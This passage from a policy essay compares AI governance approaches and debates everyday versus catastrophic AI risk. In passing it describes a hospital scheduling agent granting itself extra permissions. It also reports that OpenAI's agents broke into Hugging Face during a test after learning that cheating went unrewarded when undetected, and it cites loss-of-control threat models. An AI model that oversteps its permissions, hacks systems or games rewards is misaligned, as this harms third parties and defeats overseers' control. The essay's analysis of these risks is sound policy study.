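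The second model could appeal to an American administration that dislikes regulation, because it can use purchasing rules and needs no new statute. It might work well on companies that want defence contracts. It would not cover a developer that gives its AI away and sells nothing to the government, so it would miss the hacking model from the earlier comparison.

RAND researchers say that people who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe should favour government standards, while others can accept lighter arrangements. This is reasonable, but it makes the choice depend on the likelihood of catastrophe, which is the probability experts disagree about most.

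### Speed and staying power

Guidance is quicker to write and easier to correct than statute. The American agencies published their ten practices for runaway agents about three months after the Hugging Face attack. California's legislature still has to turn the governor's November proposals into law, and the EU needed an amending law to postpone a deadline. Companies may also be more candid in a voluntary document, since a prosecutor is less likely to use it against them.

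A statute covers companies that would never volunteer, such as Meta, which refused to sign the EU's code. Six companies that signed the Seoul commitments ignored them for a long time, with no penalty for doing so, and a developer that makes no promises attracts even less attention. A statute also helps careful smaller companies, because they don't have to compete with rivals that save money by skipping tests.

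A statute is also harder to undo. President Trump could rescind Biden's reporting requirement by signing an order, and Anthropic gave up its pledge without anyone's permission, but legislators must vote in public to repeal a law, as Colorado's did.

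## One framework for both kinds of risk, or separate ones

Governments differ on whether to cover everyday and extreme AI risks together. China's drafters put every risk on one list, the European Union and South Korea each wrote one law with two sets of duties, and California, New York and Illinois each wrote a separate law for catastrophic risk. Researchers and campaigners also disagree. Some want to combine the two kinds of risk, some want to separate them, and others care more about which kind governments tackle first than about the number of documents.

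### Small harms that add up

The main theoretical case for covering both kinds of risk in one framework comes from *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024). An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Most writers imagine a "decisive" version, in which one extremely capable system causes a sudden disaster. Kasirzadeh adds an "accumulative" version, in which smaller harms weaken society for years until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Greenhouse gases work similarly, since each emission is minor but the total changes the climate.

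In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens closely. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars. A government that had dealt better with fraud, job losses and surveillance would have a better chance of recovering from the same blackout.

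One objection to Kasirzadeh's theory is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's societies are far more closely connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic does show how fast a shock can travel, but most countries came through it, so it is weaker evidence for an irreversible collapse. The theory is also hard to apply, because Kasirzadeh wants officials to watch for critical thresholds but leaves open how to set them. A regulator could not yet say how much fraud or unemployment is too much. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the more modest claim that present AI harms can make other existential dangers worse. False reports during a nuclear crisis would be an example.

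Another argument for a single framework is practical and doesn't depend on any theory of collapse. If a hospital's scheduling agent gives itself extra permissions to finish a task, the hospital has a privacy problem and researchers who study loss of control have an early example of the behaviour they fear, so one incident report can serve both groups.

Experts can also rate both kinds of risk on one scale. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts estimated how severe each risk would be, from negligible to catastrophic, across ten areas including physical harm, privacy and civil rights. They expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* argues that visible progress on present harms sustains support for long-term work, and that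 aircraft safety developed this way, from early inspections to strict rules. The comparison may not hold for extreme risks, because even the worst air crashes killed hundreds of people rather than millions and left investigators able to study the wreckage.

Kasirzadeh proposes dividing oversight rather than writing a single rulebook. Bodies in each sector would monitor everyday harms and share their data, while a central authority would oversee the most advanced AI, much as international inspectors watch for nuclear weapons. The aim is to close the gaps between separate lists of risks, which Kasirzadeh calls "the risk fragmentation problem".

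### Different evidence, regulators and secrecy

More governments have separated the two kinds of risk in practice than have set out a theory for doing so. Britain's government separated them when it removed bias from its AI institute's remit. Some scientists also see the two kinds as different in nature. Kasirzadeh recounts that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, told CNN in 2023 that his concerns were "different" from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious".

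Investigating everyday risks is very different from investigating extreme ones. An investigator who suspects a hiring tool of bias can compare its decisions on thousands of applicants, and needs to know discrimination law. Finding out whether a model could help make a weapon takes a laboratory and possibly a security clearance. Applicants should be able to see the results of a bias test, but publishing the results of a weapons-capability test might help an attacker.

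Secrecy causes problems even where there is a good reason for it. In *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball, who contributed to the White House's AI Action Plan, argues that the classified American review had become a licensing system in practice. He writes that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to pass. A small vendor of hiring software would cope with that uncertainty much less well than OpenAI, which is a reason to keep the vendor's product under a different procedure.

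Defences against one kind of risk can make the other worse. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that restricting powerful models to a few companies might help to contain a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, but would concentrate economic power. Encouraging open models would spread that power but make a superintelligence harder to contain. Separate frameworks would not remove this conflict, because two agencies could give opposite instructions about the same open-weight model and a minister would have to choose between them.

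These are good reasons for separate tests, staff and publication rules, but weaker reasons for separate risk lists or incident reports, because the people who first notice an incident often can't tell which kind of risk it involves.

### Extreme risks first

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue for putting extreme risks first. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned about advanced AI. They expect AI to outperform human experts at all intellectual work soon, and believe that "the default trajectory has a high likelihood of catastrophe", possibly including extinction. They list four dangers, which are loss of control, misuse by rogue actors, war between great powers, and a dictatorship that nobody can remove. If they are right, a later government could fix a problem such as a biased lending tool,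 but only if catastrophe is avoided first.

This position doesn't require certainty about the danger. The title of *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial against talk of AI doomsday, expresses the principle that the larger the possible disaster, the less evidence people need to take it seriously. A comment under Zvi Mowshowitz's *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* adds that halting AI development would also give governments time to deal with job losses and other social harms, whereas repairing a biased tool does nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

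A halt would also delay AI's benefits, and some of the harm would fall on people who might have gained from a new treatment. The case for a halt therefore depends heavily on how likely the catastrophe is.

### Everyday harms and resilience first

Many critics of the extinction debate accept that AI could do enormous damage. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously but argue that extreme positions, optimistic or pessimistic, undermine effective governance. They want governments to hold companies accountable for the AI in use now.

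Narayanan and Kapoor go further and call catastrophic misalignment, where an AI pursues goals its makers never intended, a "speculative" risk, meaning one that could turn out to be zero. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary testing to catch dangerous systems. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owner would shut it down long before trusting it with more important work. They worry more about entrenched discrimination, inequality and the erosion of trust, which they think are serious but unlikely to end humanity.

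An incident in the summer of 2026 weakened the argument about testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had trusted them with real work. An essay in Breakthrough Journal responds that the agents had learned to cheat because training rewarded undetected cheating, and that OpenAI had deliberately disabled its usual safeguards. This explains the incident, but other developers could make the same mistakes. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects several of Narayanan and Kapoor's premises, including the claim that people can keep advanced AI under control without first giving it the right goals.

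The Breakthrough writers only partly share the view that everyday harms come first. They want attention on what people might do with AI, including with nuclear and biological weapons, and object mainly to using extinction as the standard. By their account, a 2025 RAND study ruled out extinction by nuclear war only because the world has too few warheads, and such a war would still kill hundreds of millions of people.

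Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their follow-up for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, gives biological attacks as an example. An attacker who gets instructions from a chatbot still needs materials, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous substances. Those measures work just as well against an attacker who never used AI. Similarly, programs that find software flaws faster than any person have been freely available for years, and they became standard tools for defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI models helps for only a few months, until downloadable models catch up.

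However, resilience requires many agencies, hospitals and utilities to act, while a president can act alone to restrict a few AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government's record on resilience has been poor. A government that rejects restrictions and then fails to pay for resilience is protected by neither.

They also list "no regret" policies, which help whatever AI turns out to be. These include incident reporting, early-warning systems, whistleblower protection and transparency rules for developers. Mowshowitz, who worries far more about extinction, also thinks most measures against one kind of risk help with the other or leave it unchanged.

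### A thousand deaths a year

The order of priorities can depend heavily on one estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that wrong medical advice from chatbots kills 1,000 people every year, and that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an AI-aided attack that kills a million. The attack's expected toll is also 1,000 deaths a year, so the two risks are equal. If expert estimates of the attack's chance range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, its expected toll ranges from 100 to 10,000 deaths a year, and it could rank either below or above wrong medical advice.

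| Yearly chance of the attack | Expected deaths a year | Compared with the bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | A tenth as many |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | The same |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | Ten times as many |

If a minister gives the three estimates equal weight, the most alarmed expert in effect sets the priority. The average chance is 0.37% and the expected toll is 3,700 deaths a year, nearly all of which comes from the highest estimate.

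Estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe differ widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%, and Yann LeCun, another pioneer, well below that of nuclear war. Some of these people mean extinction and others the collapse of civilisation. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they think governments should not base policy on such figures, because forecasters have no similar past events or precise model to work from. They acknowledge that concrete evidence may come too late, but also note that governments don't worry much about alien invasions.

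Irreversibility can raise the toll directly. If the engineered disease keeps circulating and kills 20,000 people a year for the next 50 years, it kills another million, and the expected toll in the middle row doubles to 2,000. Even tiny chances of extinction matter, since a 1 in 8 million yearly chance of losing all 8 billion people also has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year. People who also count the lives of future generations would rank extinction above almost everything, however unlikely it was. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that calculations with infinite losses tend to lead to absurd conclusions.

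Officials also have little chance to learn from mistakes when the harm is irreversible. If an attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, there is a 99% chance that none happens in a decade, so a government that does nothing will probably look sensible until one does. This is a good reason to spend more on extreme risks than the expected toll alone suggests. But restrictions can be hard to reverse too, and Narayanan and Kapoor fear a permanent expansion of government power over what people may publish and build.

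Officials also need to know what each measure would achieve. Suppose that for the same money they could either check medical chatbots, which would save 50 people a year, or detect new diseases earlier, which would cut the attack's expected toll by 20%. At the lowest estimate of that toll, earlier detection would save only 20 people a year, so the chatbot checks would be better. But if earlier detection also saved 40 people a year from ordinary outbreaks, it would save 60 in total at the lowest estimate and 2,040 at the highest, so it would be the better choice whichever expert is right. If it saved only 20 people a year from ordinary outbreaks, the choice would again depend on the estimate. Officials can measure the benefit in ordinary outbreaks, so they have a better basis for this decision than for ranking the two risks.

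### Whether one worry crowds out the other

Critics have long argued that talk of extinction distracts from harms that are already happening. In the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, says the companies' recent warnings are "deprioritizing" present dangers such as military AI that already kills people.

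Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how news headlines about AI affect public opinion in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in topic. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious these would be.

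Reading headlines about existential risks raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause such catastrophes by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, which they thought more likely than catastrophes whatever they had read. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which is the distraction critics predict. But the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

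Other studies also find that everyday harms compete well with existential risk for public attention. In message tests with 1,063 people, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that risks to jobs and children were the most likely to mobilise people and existential risk the least. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that existential risk made up only a small part of news coverage of AI in 27 countries.

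None of this evidence measures budgets or officials' time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, points out that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. There is much less evidence on those questions. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found that more than 80% of collaborations stay within either AI safety or AI ethics, and that a handful of researchers provide most of the links between them. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), one interviewed expert says that "the safety groups have money and presence". But a funding gap between the two fields would not show that one had taken money from the other.

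Some critics argue that talk of extinction attracts investment in AI, and that this investment draws attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that they would need to show that both steps happen. Its simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then caused the worry.

Narayanan has withdrawn his own version of the distraction argument. He says that since President Biden's 2023 order on AI, campaigners for AI safety and for AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work, even though they are unwilling to cooperate. Mowshowitz thinks disputes over AI ethics have hurt the safety cause by making "safety" a toxic word in Trump's Washington. Both rely only on their own observations of politics.

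Researchers could test these claims by tracking official agendas. *Regulating AI* (2026) counted how many reports by American state committees mention each AI risk and compared the shares with those in academic research. Repeating the count for each year would show whether mentions of bias fall when mentions of catastrophe rise.

### Orphan risks

Companies also decide which risks get attention, and some risks fall under neither their catastrophe policies nor their ordinary compliance work. Andrew Maynard, who studies the risks of new technologies, calls these "orphan risks" in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (The Future of Being Human). He compared documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He worked on an earlier version of the paper with Fable 5, made by Anthropic, one of the companies he judges, and then rewrote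 it himself.

His main example is persuasion. OpenAI's first safety policy, in December 2023, tracked four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons, models that act autonomously, and models that change people's beliefs. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion because the new version covered only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI would instead address persuasion through usage rules and misuse investigations, without published thresholds. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. In May 2026, OpenAI included a similar risk, "harmful manipulation", in the document it wrote to comply with new laws.

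Maynard concludes that a risk tends to remain in a company's own policy if it is measurable, severe and easy to audit, and if managing it does not put the company at too great a disadvantage to its competitors. He calls the gap between the risks a company selects and those regulators select for it the "safety differential".

He credits regulators in both California and the EU with the return of manipulation, but judging by the laws, Europe seems mostly responsible. A campaign that misleads millions of voters would not normally meet the definition of a catastrophe in California's SB 53. The other regimes vary widely.

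| Regime | Large-scale manipulation by a frontier model |
|---|---|
| China | On the framework's list as advice; binding rules on political content |
| United States (federal) | Outside the secret review, which tests hacking; the White House wants misinformation out of NIST's advice |
| United Kingdom | No duty on developers to test for it |
| European Union | One of four risks that signatories of the code must assess |
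| South Korea | Labels on deepfakes; no model yet under the duties for high-performance AI |
| California | Normally outside SB 53 |

Including a risk in a single framework doesn't guarantee that anyone will manage it. China's framework has included risks to people's thinking since version 1.0, as Chin records, but a listed risk can still get little attention. The state think tank CAICT, for example, ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority. Manipulation has a firmer place in Europe because a binding law supports the code that lists it, but results are limited so far, since OpenAI describes its work on manipulation as exploratory.

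The EU's combined law also leaves some risks uncovered, such as emotional dependence on text-only companion chatbots. No single conversation would count as a catastrophe, and the harm may be too gradual to appear in an incident report.

Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk is the hardest to fit into these frameworks, because it comes from many products and companies at once. Most duties in these regimes apply to one model, one system or one incident, and none of the six clearly makes an office responsible for adding up the harms. Public databases of AI incidents count some of them, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database, one of the best known, takes its entries from news reports. It would leave out any harm that journalists don't notice.
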